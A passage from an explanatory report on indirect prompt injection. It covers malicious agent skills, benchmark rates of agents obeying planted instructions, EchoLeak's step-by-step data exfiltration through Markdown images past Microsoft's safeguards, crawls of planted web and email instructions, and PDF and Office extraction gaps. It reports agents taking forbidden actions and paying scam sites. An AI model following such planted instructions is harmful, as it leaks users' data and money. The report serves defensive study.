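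Liu and colleagues found a similar division on the other two registries. Of their 157 malicious skills, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, 16 tried to override the instructions without running outside code, and eight did both. The researchers also report that 84.2% of the 632 flaws were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% were in scripts and other executable code. About a third of the flaws (209) were instructions of the kind that manipulate a model. Markdown files can also contain commands and download links, so a flaw in one is not necessarily prompt injection.

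### What got past ClawHub's scanners

After the February reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. The known campaigns mostly disappeared. When Zhao and colleagues looked again on July 15, they could find only 23 of the 627 malicious skills from their study in the registry, and ClawHub had labelled all 23 as malicious or suspicious.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for what the scanners had missed between February and May 2026. It found five malicious skills that users could still download:

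- Two posed as assistants for financial traders and delivered an infostealer. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the skills from February, with new servers behind it.
- One contained so much padding that many scanners would skip it because of its size. Another company had exposed this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May.
- One, called money-radar, gave advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Its instructions had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and always recommend them through links that could earn the publisher a commission.
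- One, called letssendit, had agents pay cryptocurrency into a shared pool for the launch of a new token. The operator could buy the token at the lowest price before the agents received any, then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases are too few to establish how often the scanners failed, but the last two show a type of harm that a malware scanner isn't built to find. The money-radar skill's text made the agent give advice that served the publisher, without needing to install malware or steal a password. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time by editing the list.

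Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, measured the scanners more systematically. By June, ClawHub had grown to 65,175 skills, almost double the number in March, and carried verdicts from VirusTotal, from a scanner that uses a language model, and from one that matches patterns in the files. All three had given a verdict on 61,990 skills. They disagreed on 23,702 of these and agreed on a warning for only 446.

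To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. Of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, the language-model scanner had flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern matcher 22%. These figures come from a pool of 276 skills whose exact versions Xiong and Zhang could reconstruct, so they may not hold for the whole registry. The reviewers marked skills that raised a concern, which is a broader category than malware.

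Scanners have difficulty telling malicious skills from legitimate ones because both do many of the same things. Xiong and Zhang found signs of command execution in 58% of the skills they could read and of network access in 57%.

*MalSkillBench* helps to explain VirusTotal's low score. VirusTotal is good at recognising skills that lead to known malware, but much worse at judging whether an agent should follow an instruction. Guo and colleagues found that it caught 99.3% of the real ClawHub skills that delivered malware but only three of the 33 that stole passwords and keys in other ways. Malware delivery was so common among the real skills that VirusTotal still caught 87.9% of them overall. On the full benchmark, which adds more than 3,000 generated skills covering a wider range of attacks, the rate fell to 21.6%.

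### How often agents follow a hostile skill

Schmotz and colleagues used Skill-Inject, a benchmark built on 23 skills, to test how agents react to malicious skills. They wrote 30 planted instructions that no agent should ever follow, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom, and 41 that might be legitimate in some settings, like the backup example. They paired these with ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases, which they ran in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The newest models tested were from late 2025.

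The attack success rate for the obviously harmful instructions ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in 15.9% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 18.3%. The researchers then tried five variations of each attack on a smaller set. At least one variation worked for 16.7% of the attacks against Opus 4.5 and for 83.3% against Gemini 3 Flash.

The ambiguous instructions succeeded more often, at 41% to 79% depending on the model. But an agent that backs up a file to an unfamiliar server hasn't clearly done anything wrong if nobody has told it which servers to trust. Schmotz and colleagues therefore added a policy to the agent's standing instructions that either forbade the action or approved it. A perfect agent would never follow the planted instruction when the policy forbade it and always follow it when the policy approved it. Averaged over three models,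 the agents followed it in 46.8% of runs with no policy, 26.1% when it was forbidden and 43.1% when it was approved.

The warning helped, but the agents still took the forbidden action about a quarter of the time. Permission didn't make them more likely to take it. One explanation is that they responded to how suspicious an instruction looked and gave too little weight to whether anyone had authorised it.

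Skill-Inject also compared text with code. The ambiguous attacks succeeded in 71.8% of runs when the harmful step was in a script that came with the skill, and in 53.8% when it was in the Markdown. For the obviously harmful attacks, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. The agent often ran the script without reading it first. Scripts were still more dangerous than text, consistent with the old ranking of file types, but the gap was small.

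### Is Markdown an installer?

Meller wrote of the ClawHub attacks that "Markdown is an installer." With the Twitter skill, a user who added a page of text to an agent could end up with new software on the computer, as if they had run an installation program.

The comparison has limits, though, because the text's effect depends on whether the agent complies and what tools it has. The agents in Skill-Inject often declined, and OpenDevin's sandbox stopped the planted README from getting any data out. Meller adds that an agent without a terminal can still do damage by presenting a malicious command as the standard setup step, so that the user does the installing.

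The term "installer" is too narrow for the money-radar skill and NVIDIA's AGENTS.md, which did harm by changing how the agent behaved, without the agent installing anything. They were more like the configuration files that Chrome's developers once ranked above programs. Those files are also plain text and change what another program does.

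## How common are planted instructions in web pages and email?

An email can deliver a planted instruction without an attachment. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose its user's private data. Copilot, an assistant that works across Outlook, Teams and the Office programs, searches the user's mail and files for material relevant to a question. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

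Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched the mailbox and files, and the attacker's email was among the results.
3. The model followed the instructions. It took sensitive details from the other material in its context window and put them into the web address of an image in its answer.
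4. The program displaying the answer requested the image from that address, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee never had to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked only if the employee used Copilot and its search retrieved the email.

Aim found a way around each of Microsoft's three relevant safeguards: a classifier that looked for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which the display could load images.

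Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published its findings on June 11. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit. It affected a real product, but the only known attack was Aim's own demonstration.

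### Markdown as a way out

EchoLeak depended on two interpreters. The model acted on the prose in the email, and then the chat window acted on the Markdown in the model's answer. A Markdown image is written as text that includes a web address. To display the image, a program has to contact that address, which can contain other data that the server can record. A link can leak data the same way, but only when someone clicks it. If Notepad displayed the same answer, no data would leave the computer.

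*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, discovered in February 2024, that let a phishing email make the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click the link for the data to leak, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Simon Willison counted a dozen products with similar leaks. He reported another in early 2026, in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. When a user of the email program Superhuman asked for a summary of recent mail, one planted email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's Google Form.

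The conventional fix for this route is to stop the chat window from loading outside images or showing outside links. Amazon stopped showing outside links in Q, its business assistant. The fix works even if the model follows the planted instruction. Allowing only approved sites is weaker, because an approved site may store data or pass it on. The Superhuman leak used a Google address that the program allowed, and EchoLeak used one of Microsoft's own services.

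Blocking images and links in the display doesn't help if the agent can visit web addresses itself. In ShadowLeak, which researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, a planted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and open an attacker's web address with the data included in it. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might not show up in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there is no evidence of victims in this case either.

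### Present, delivered and followed

With EchoLeak, researchers showed that a model would follow a planted instruction, but nobody found one in a customer's mail. Most reports on prevalence have the reverse problem: they count planted instructions without showing that any agent obeyed one. It helps to keep three quantities apart:

- **Present:** the instruction exists in a page or an email.
- **Delivered:** the instruction reaches a model's context window.
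- **Followed:** the model does what the instruction asks.

The technology writer Adrian Saxton measured all three in a small test, described in *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026). In September 2026, Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden from human readers and one in a visible note. The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and say that the £52 annual subscription was free.

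Saxton then asked the agents on his home system about the bins in three ways: from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. The text extractor dropped two of the six instructions, one in a code comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the agents as ordinary page text. In all three runs the agent gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted, and followed none of them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new files, tasks, sent mail or agents.

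Six instructions were present, four were delivered and none was followed. The three runs therefore included 12 deliveries without a success, which is encouraging but not very informative. Even if the 12 were independent, a true success rate of 22% would produce no successes about one time in 20. Saxton doesn't rely on the result. Once an agent has read a web page, his system blocks it from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of the run.

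### What a crawl of 1.2 billion addresses found

The best evidence on how common planted instructions are on the web comes from a large survey that Khodayari and colleagues conducted before their experiment with 13 models. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches by grouping similar ones and reviewing unclear cases individually.

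The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, of which 12,075 were real instructions to a model. Many of the rest came from tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection, so counting phrase matches alone would have more than doubled the total. The confirmed instructions were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. The added cases help show what people plant, but not how common it is, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched their search phrases. The totals also include many copies. A single template accounts for 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, and 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions.

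The researchers sorted the instructions by apparent aim. Some have more than one aim, so the rows overlap:

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, usually by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
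| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Few of these instructions look like attempts to rob an agent's user. In the Common Crawl sample, the site's own operator had planted 80.6% of them, often apparently to annoy or deter companies that collect web text for AI. Another 17.6% were in material that other organisations had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. An employer might, for example, ask AI systems to begin any job application with a certain phrase in order to spot automated applicants. All of these instructions still count as indirect prompt injection, and a user who wanted a summary may get nonsense instead, but the total is a poor measure of crime. The two smallest groups of concern are 13 attempts to extract secrets and 157 attempts to make a system run commands, some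 of them destructive.

The survey's count is also a lower bound. It would miss instructions in other languages, in images, or in wording not on the list, as well as pages that show an instruction only to AI agents. Activity may have grown since then. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Old instructions also tend to stay up. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction at that time.

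### How many of them would reach a model?

Just over half of the 15,387 instructions were in HTTP headers, the information a web server sends along with a page. Others were in code comments or in data meant for search engines. An agent that receives only the text of ordinary page elements, visible or hidden, would get at most 4,608 of the instructions (30%), while one that receives the server's full response could get nearly all of them.

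How often an agent encounters planted instructions also depends on which pages it visits. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that mostly reads well-known sites should encounter fewer instructions than the crawl suggests. An attacker can increase exposure by getting a page with planted instructions to rank highly in search results.

Models followed the planted instructions in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, were the most susceptible, complying in 8.0% of plain-text runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The two commercial models complied in 5 of 800 runs and pointed out the instruction in about a quarter. These rates include any runs in which the model couldn't see the instruction, such as when it was in a header missing from the plain-text version, so the rate for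 instructions that reached the model could be higher. The models had no tools, so the experiment couldn't measure how often an agent would go on to send or delete something.

### Fake sites for agents that can pay

Security companies have found web pages with more clearly criminal aims. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns from 2026. One used a fake documentation page for a software library. Hidden text on the page presented a $3 licence key as the fix for a programming error and directed the agent to pay for it. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so the page could cheat them too. The other copied the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to get models to recommend the copy as the official site.

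Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, then tested it with 26 models, using no real money. Four models paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another. None of the 26 models accepted it when the agent also had the real site for comparison.

The tests show that some models would follow these instructions if they encountered them. Sandbox tests can't show that anyone lost money, although Zscaler says the results demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The cryptocurrency wallet on the documentation page had received payments, but these were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. Zscaler sells web security, and its post names the product signature that detects the threat.

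Other accounts omit these distinctions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary that attributes unauthorised payments and financial losses to the campaigns. Zscaler had reported payments by its own test agent and unexplained deposits in a wallet.

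### Phishing email

No public survey of email is comparable to the web crawl. Most of the figures come from companies that sell email filtering. These companies see a great deal of hostile mail, but they also benefit when customers worry about it.

The largest number needs careful reading because it counts a technique that spammers used long before language models existed. Barracuda, one of these companies, has detected more than a million phishing attacks that use "text salting", according to Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026). The sender adds a large amount of harmless text that the recipient can't see, hoping a filter will classify the whole message as harmless.

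Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security, another email security company, call the same trick indirect prompt injection. They give examples in which the hidden text came from an Adidas newsletter and a romance novel. Neither example meets the definition used here, because the text contains no instruction and is only meant to mislead a classifier about the kind of email it is processing. Bertiger and Wescott say they seldom see the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines. They put it at "less than 1%", but don't make clear whether that is a share of all email, of attacks or of suspected injections. The estimate is more credible because their company could benefit from a higher one.

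Hidden characters are also an unreliable sign of planted instructions. Microsoft (2026) observed a high-volume phishing campaign that used invisible characters best known from prompt-injection research, but for a different purpose.

Some phishing emails contain planted instructions, and many of the published examples target the security scanner. In September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice contained hidden text telling a language model to classify it as harmless, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a later campaign against Sublime's customers. The attackers wrote an ordinary request to review a document and, below it, added text that imitated background information from trusted software. Sublime's scanner still flagged the emails.

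Scanners that use a language model are a convenient target because they are almost certain to read the message. An assistant will read it only if the recipient uses one and it opens or retrieves that email. Bertiger and Wescott expect attacks on agents that manage mailboxes to remain rare until such agents are common.

There is little evidence that the scanners follow these instructions. Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had seen a few dozen distinct cases of the hidden-text trick in one week and none that worked. But a filtering company can count the messages it catches much more easily than those that get past it, so its records tend to understate the success rate.

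Attackers have begun to target recipients' assistants as well. In October 2026, Barracuda described a phishing email with a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might present it as urgent. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Later that month, Sublime Security reported an invoice-fraud campaign that also targeted email agents.

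The security company Permiso found in its own tests that text added to an email could make Copilot show a believable but false security alert in its summary of the message. An employee who distrusts a stranger's email might still believe the same warning in Copilot's window.

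## How can a PDF or Office file tell the model something its reader cannot see?

A person who opens a PDF sees the rendered page. A language model usually gets text extracted from the file, which can differ from what the page shows. Someone might check a contract on screen, find nothing wrong, and hand it to an agent that reads different terms.

### Drawing a page and extracting its text

A PDF page is largely a list of drawing commands that position text and identify its characters by code numbers. To draw the page, a viewer looks up each number in a font and paints the matching shape. To extract the text, a program uses a separate mapping in the file from numbers to letters. If that mapping is missing, the program has to infer the letters, and programs differ in how they do this.

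This separation is useful. Many fonts draw "fi" as one joined shape, but someone searching for "file" needs the program to treat it as two letters. A scanned page is only a picture, so scanning software often adds an invisible layer of text to make it searchable. Screen readers, which read documents aloud to blind people, also depend on extracted text.

The international PDF standard, ISO 32000, lets display and text extraction use different information and doesn't require their results to agree. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) doesn't consider this a defect in the standard, which is older than language models. The problem arises when a company connects an extractor to a model and assumes that the model will read what the user saw.

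### Split-view PDFs

Liu and Ming call a file a "split-view PDF" when its drawn page and extracted text differ in meaning. They require the extracted text to contain no material claim that is absent from the visible page or contradicts it, and to include anything visible whose omission would change the result of the user's task.

To find ways of breaking these requirements, they generated small test files from a machine-readable version of the standard and ran them through several PDF programs. Of 532 groups of tests, 72 produced differences in the extracted text. Many had the same cause, and merging them left 25 distinct "extraction gaps" in four families:

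- **Semantic overrides:** the file declares text that differs from what the page shows.
- **Hidden semantic injection:** the extractor returns text that a reader can't see.
- **Reading-order splits:** the visible words come out in a different order.
- **Font-decoding splits:** the page looks right, but the extractor recovers the wrong characters.

Only hidden semantic injection involves hidden text, so a filter that removes invisible text would miss the other three families.

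Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF viewers, code libraries and conversion tools. Ten of these can both draw a page and extract its text, so they could compare the two outputs for each program. None of the ten was consistent across all 25 gaps. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches (9), partly because some other test files produced errors. PDFium, the PDF engine in Chrome, had the most (22).

A mismatch matters only if it affects what the model tells the user. The researchers therefore built mismatches into one-page documents and sent them to seven commercial services, asking for a summary or a fact. The planted text contained harmless false claims and wrong answers, but no instructions. They counted a mismatch as exposed if the service repeated the planted content in at least one of ten attempts.

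By this measure, each service exposed between 12 and 21 of the 25 gaps. The threshold was only one success in ten, but of the 169 pairings of an attack and a service that worked at all, 161 worked at least eight times in ten. In 1,260 control runs with the gaps removed, no service repeated a planted claim.

### Why the model's name says little

The number of exposed gaps depended mainly on the software that prepared the file. Liu and Ming tested some models through more than one route:

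| Model | Developer's own API | Another company's cloud | Web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | Not tested | 0 for one page, 21 for 120 pages |

Using a stronger model didn't necessarily help. Three Anthropic models of different sizes, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, exposed the same 15 gaps. Running a model locally didn't fix this either. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for doing so, passed the planted content to the model for 16 and 17 gaps, respectively.

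Gemini's web chat showed no gaps between what the reader saw and what the model received at 1, 40 or 80 pages, which suggests that it was working from pictures of the pages. At 120 pages it behaved as if it had switched to extracted text, perhaps to save money, without telling the user. A security team that had tested it only with short files would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

The result for GPT-5.4 is also surprising because, according to OpenAI's documentation, its API gives the model a picture of each PDF page along with the text. If the API did so in these tests, the picture was not enough to make the model notice the difference or prefer what the page showed.

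The main tests used models from March 2026, and vendors can change their extraction software without renaming a model, so the exact counts may be out of date. But a newer model name alone is not evidence that the gaps have closed. GPT-5.5 still exposed 18 gaps, compared with 21 for GPT-5.4.

### Word, Excel and PowerPoint

An Office file is a compressed package of linked parts. Its text may be in the main body, footers, comments, speaker notes, image descriptions or hidden rows. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, divides an extractor's work into three decisions: which content to include, whether to apply its display rules, and how to turn a two-dimensional layout into a single sequence. Word, Excel and PowerPoint make these decisions when they display the file, and an extractor may make them differently.

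Li tested ten widely used extractors by putting unique marker strings in the places where Office files can hold text, called channels, to see which came out. For 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from the normal view in Office. In 19 of these, an extractor returned text that a reader wouldn't see, and in the other 12 it dropped visible text. PowerPoint extractors mostly returned unseen text, such as speaker notes, while Word extractors mostly dropped visible text, such as footers and footnotes.

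These features are common in legitimate documents. In Li's sample of 2,229 real files, 71% of the presentations had speaker notes and 56% of the Word documents had footers, so a company that treated them as signs of an attack would flag most of its own files.

### A budget of $1,000 or $1,000,000

Excel stores a number separately from the rule for displaying it. People who prepare financial tables often use a rule that shows amounts in thousands, which keeps the columns short. Li's main example is a budget that uses such a rule:

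1. The cell for the total stores 1,000,000.
2. The display rule divides the stored number by 1,000 and adds a dollar sign.
3. A person who opens the file in Excel sees $1,000.
4. The extractor returns the stored number without applying the rule.
5. The model reads 1,000,000 and gives that as the total.

If a spreadsheet cell displays $1,000 but stores a number a thousand times larger, a manager could approve the budget at $1,000 while an agent acts on the larger figure. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number, and Apache Tika/POI returned the displayed $1,000.

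The same mismatch can cause errors without an attacker. When a cell stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000, a legitimate table usually has a heading such as "in thousands", so readers know the figure means a million dollars. If an extractor returns the heading with the stored value, a model could take the total to be a billion. Li found that 7% of 917 real spreadsheets contained a displayed value that differed materially from the stored one.

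To check that the extracted text was causing the errors, Li gave it directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 and asked for the total. All three answered 1,000,000 in all ten trials. When Li gave them text from a clean version of the file, they always answered $1,000. Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the sum of the individual items, and they matched because the extractor had returned the items unscaled too.

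This file contains no instruction. The model does what its user asked and answers correctly from the text it received, so the attack is misinformation, not prompt injection. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data, using files only as information, would still report 1,000,000. Content disarm wouldn't help either, because the file has no macro or script to remove.

### Tests on eight assistants and agents

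Li built five attack files, none containing an instruction to divert the model from its task. Besides the number format, they used a hidden false claim, a safety limit in a footer that some extractors drop, a slide whose extracted word order swaps the parties to a contract, and a hidden fragment that reverses the meaning of a visible word. In October 2026, Li ran each file ten times on four chat assistants and four coding agents. Li counted a trial as a successful attack only if the system adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

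| System | Misled by the number format (of 10) | Misled by any of the five files (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 50 |
| Claude | 10 | 40 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 40 |
| ChatGPT | 10 | 20 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 43 |
| Codex | 9 | 41 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 12 |
| Google Antigravity | 1 | 11 |

The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, and each system failed all ten trials with at least one file. The trials used a few crafted files, so the results don't show how often ordinary documents mislead these systems.

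As with PDFs, products from the same company gave very different results. The Office files misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%. The two most resistant agents, Claude Code and Antigravity, unpacked the Office file and inspected its parts, while Copilot CLI and Codex relied on standard extraction. Antigravity sometimes reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000, which alerts the user to the mismatch.

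### Prism

Li's proposed defence, Prism, is meant to give the model the text that a person would see. The first of its two parts, a "static interpreter", works directly from the file and applies the Office standard's rules for which text is visible and how numbers appear. It takes about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for a common extractor.

The standard doesn't specify everything, such as the order in which to read the text boxes on a slide. For these cases, Prism uses a "render oracle", which renders the document with two different programs, has a vision model read each image, and compares the two readings. If they agree, Prism uses that order. Otherwise it flags the passage as ambiguous. This takes about 12 seconds per document.

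A company can use Prism in place of its extractor or to check the extractor's output. Prism corrected all five attack files. Li then made 28 more files for the attacks that the static interpreter handles and gave them to the three models. The models were wrong in all 84 answers based on ordinary extraction and in none of the 84 based on Prism's text. When used as a check on 193 harmless documents, Prism raised five false alarms, some of which pointed to real differences between the extracted text and the visible page.

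These are strong results, but Li designed both the attacks and the defence. The static interpreter doesn't cover text in Excel charts or the contents of PowerPoint files, so almost every presentation needs the slow part of Prism. Text too small to see got past the static interpreter in one test, and Li has not yet tested whether the render oracle would catch it. An attacker could also use visible text to try to influence the vision model that reads the pictures.

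Even if Prism worked perfectly, it would only make the text the model receives match the visible page, so a visible instruction would still reach the model. If a parking note contains a visible instruction to end summaries with "marmalade", Prism should preserve it.

### A quiz with an invisible question

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested a case between misinformation and an obvious planted command. Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five questions and an optional challenge. The second version also had a sixth question that appeared only in the extractable text. Howard asked Claude and Codex to prepare a complete answer sheet for each version.

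Both assistants solved the sixth question correctly and noted that it wasn't on the printed page. Claude wrote that it included the question for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, but it still answered the question.

Neither assistant complied with the file's other hidden requests, which included one asking the assistant to identify itself and one involving a cryptographic signature. Both assistants seem to have recognised that these requests had nothing to do with a quiz, but a sixth algebra question resembled the work the user had asked for. Similarly, an agent handling an invoice might refuse an out-of-place command but still process an extra item that no person can see.

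Howard ran each model only once on each version, so the test can't show how often this happens, but it does show that noticing hidden text and leaving it out are separate steps. An extra algebra problem on an answer sheet is harmless, and the note about the printed page let the user see what happened, but an agent that sends payments may act before anyone reads its note.

### Hidden prompts in research papers

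Researchers have hidden text in their papers to try to get better reviews. Journals and conferences usually have other researchers assess a paper before accepting it, and some of these peer reviewers now paste papers into a chatbot. Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* (July 2025) reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a public site where researchers post work before formal review, contained hidden prompts instructing AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan and KAIST in South Korea.

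Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 papers with hidden prompts. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, with major strengths to praise and only trivial weaknesses to mention. The journal *Nature* also found 18 papers and linked their authors to 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026). Nikkei's lower figures count only lead authors.

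All these counts are minimums, because an author could hide a prompt in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly. Outsiders have no access to conference submission systems to check. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites, which may mean the practice had not spread far beyond computer science.

Some authors defended the prompts as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because the prompts consistently favoured the authors. A real trap would have the model do something neutral or conspicuous, such as reviewing a different paper. Lin is more cautious about motives, because many of the prompts were nearly identical, which suggests some authors copied them from others.

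Lin documents the hidden prompts but does not show that they changed any actual review. Lin cites *Are We There Yet?*, a 2024 study in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own tests, the hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a critical review, so the user's wording may matter as much as the hidden text.

Authors may not need a hidden instruction to sway an AI reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yang and colleagues repeatedly revised the presentation of papers in response to an AI reviewer's feedback, without changing the evidence. The revisions worked in 75.1% of attempts and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. Like the budget spreadsheet, these papers contained no instruction for a filter to find.

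Similar prompts have turned up in court documents. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais over a filing that contained white-on-white text addressed to AI, Lrytas reports. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reported a case in the United States that August. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, hid more prompts after being caught, according to Techdirt. A Louisiana judge, Scott Schlegel, had warned a year earlier that hidden text could bias a court's AI-generated summaries without judges seeing it.

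### Hidden instructions to catch reviewers

Conference organisers have used the same technique to detect reviewers' use of AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) called this acceptable in a 2025 statement that Willison (2025) quotes. ICML considers a hidden prompt meant to obtain a favourable review to be misconduct, even if the reviewer was breaking the rules by using AI, just as offering a bribe is wrong even though reviewers are forbidden to accept one.

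ICML put this into practice in 2026. It had two review policies, one that banned language models and one that allowed them for limited help. Only reviewers who had chosen the ban, or said that either policy was fine, had to follow it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers then looked for violations:

1. They made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
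2. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, not directly visible to a human reader, to include both phrases in any review.
3. They searched the submitted reviews for the phrases.
4. A person checked every match, in case a reviewer had merely reported finding the hidden instruction.

The dictionary gives about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer would be very unlikely to use the right one by accident. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews covered by the ban at one in 10,000.

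ICML's organisers found 795 violations by 506 reviewers. They removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The papers belonged to 398 of the reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. The organisers first reported that number as 506 and corrected it to 398 on March 26. They also dropped 51 reviewers who had used a language model for more than half of their reviews.

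The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed some use of AI, so the rate among those under the ban was higher. The method also misses many violations, because reviewers knew about it for almost the whole review period and it mainly catches people who upload the PDF and copy the model's answer with little editing. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always.

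These figures are unusually good evidence about prompt injection outside the laboratory. The web crawl only counted the instructions present, but at ICML, models followed hidden instructions in hundreds of real documents, and reviewers submitted the resulting reviews. However, adding two phrases to a review is harmless and fits the task, so models might refuse a more suspicious request far more often.

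NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, also hid prompts in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, found one when he converted a PDF to Word, which made some of the prompts visible. Auer assumed the authors had planted it and initially rejected the paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He withdrew the objection after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading an online discussion among other reviewers.

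Auer thinks such traps damage the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reports overwhelming support from researchers tired of AI-written reviews. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers, but Auer fears that others may have rejected papers without asking. He could not tell from the PDF whether the instruction came from the authors or the organisers.

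## Are images safer than text?

A model that worked from a picture of each PDF page would receive roughly what a human reader sees, which would avoid most mismatches between the displayed text and the extracted text. But a picture can contain instructions too. The request for "marmalade" is as legible in the .png version of the parking note as in the .txt version.

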